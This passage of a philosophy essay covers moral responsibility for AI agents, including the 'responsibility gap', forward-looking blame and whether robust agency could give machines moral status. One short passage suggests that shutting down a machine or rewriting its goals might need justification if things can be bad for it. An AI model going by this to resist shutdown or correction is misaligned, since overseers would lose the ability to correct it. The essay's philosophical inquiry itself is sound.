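In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada calls an agent morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. This definition concerns how we should treat the agent, whereas List uses "free will" for something that helps to explain behaviour. List thinks responsibility requires free will because a system that has no goals, no options or no control over what it does is not making choices, so there is nothing to hold it responsible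 for. But a system could meet those three conditions without understanding that some choices are wrong, so he also requires a capacity for moral thought.

This last requirement is hard to apply to language models. Anna's agent could probably explain why it would be wrong to buy her ticket with someone else's card. If moral thought is the ability to recognise and weigh moral reasons, the agent may have some of it. If moral thought also requires caring about other people, as many of us assume when we blame someone, a good explanation is not enough. List doesn't decide between these two views, though he thinks AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility.

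### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible. In outline, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that its makers did not write and its users cannot predict.
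3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

The best reply is that step 1 requires too much foresight. A dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite. Likewise, a company that sells AI agents can know that some of them will buy wrong tickets without predicting that Anna's will do so on Friday. The company chose to release them and could have made them ask before paying.

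This reply covers carelessness, but a company might take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case, as when well-maintained brakes fail. The law can still require the company to compensate the victim, because legal liability doesn't always depend on fault. The gap would then be about blame, and would not settle who should pay.

Nyholm's view that people and machines act in collaboration suggests another reply, that the people who start and supervise a machine remain responsible for what they and the machine do together. This reply works best when someone is supervising. Chai and Railton note that people still set most AI systems' goals, but that a driverless car must avoid some accidents too quickly to consult anyone. In such cases, responsibility has to rest mainly on earlier decisions about where and how the car may drive.

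We could also deny step 4 and blame the machine. Søvik's account of robots allows this to some degree, while integrated information theory rules it out for programs on conventional computers. But blaming the machine would not excuse anyone else. An employee can be responsible for a mistake while her employer is responsible for failing to train her.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give a model in particular social situations, not a property it has more or less of. They warn that a company could benefit from persuading the public to see its model as an agent, because it may then be able to shift blame onto the model. The warning is sound even if their theory of agency goes too far. People may decide whom to hold accountable, but whether a program revises its rules when its actions stop working doesn't depend on the status they give it.

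### Blame if nobody deserves it

If Pereboom's scepticism about basic desert is right, neither Anna, the company's engineers nor the AI agent can deserve blame simply for having done wrong. The responsibility gap is then not special in this sense, since nobody deserves to suffer for ordinary crimes either. In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher described a related "retribution gap". When robots cause harm, people will want to punish someone and may find no suitable target. A sceptic would say that they should give up that wish in every case.

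Pereboom keeps a forward-looking kind of blame. We can protest to a wrongdoer, ask her to recognise what she did, and hope she will change and repair her relationship with the victim. If we have to restrain her, we should treat her no more harshly than safety requires.

Kokko's point about holding machines responsible also applies to protest, which makes sense only if the machine can respond. Anna can tell her agent that it bought the wrong ticket, and it may apologise and check the date next time. But if it keeps no memory of the conversation, her protest changes nothing for the next customer. She would do better to complain to the company, which can retrain the model or limit what it may buy. The company can do this without persuading the model that it did wrong, whereas we usually owe a person an explanation and a chance to answer.

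That difference is easy to justify if nothing can be bad for the machine. If some things can be bad for it, shutting it down or rewriting its goals may also need a justification, as locking someone up does.

### Could agency give a machine moral status?

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. People usually argue about whether machines could have it by asking whether they could be conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) adds a separate argument from what it calls robust agency:

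1. Robust agency may be enough for moral status, even without consciousness.
2. Certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing may be enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems may soon have them.
4. So there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon have moral status.

Robust agency requires much more than a thermostat or even a chess program has. It involves acting on something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and its richer forms include the ability to reflect on and revise these states. In support of step 3, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* cites language agents and work on reinforcement learning, including programs that learn new tasks from a few examples and research on planning at several levels of detail. It also notes that reinforcement learning is central to agency in people and animals.

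Step 1 is the most controversial. It appeals to the idea that we should respect other agents' projects as well as spare them pain. If a being has thought about what it wants and spent years working towards it, we seem to need a reason to stop it. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who think and have goals but feel no pleasure or suffering. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, moral status does not depend on being able to suffer. But his Vulcans have both consciousness and goals, so the example doesn't show which makes killing them wrong.

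Those who think moral status requires consciousness can imagine a machine that pursues a long project, revises its aims and protests when we interfere, all without being conscious. If we stop the project, the machine feels no disappointment or loss. We can say that its goal was frustrated, but it is hard to say who is worse off. Companies, which List also counts as agents, raise a similar doubt, because when one closes, most of us worry about its employees and customers, not the company itself.

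A defender of step 1 can answer that harm does not always involve a bad experience. Someone whose friends secretly betray her may be worse off even if she never finds out and her life feels just as good. This is a reasonable view of betrayal, but the truth could still have hurt her, and she enjoys the friendship she thinks she has. The example shows at most that a particular harm need not be felt, which leaves open whether a being that can feel nothing can be harmed.
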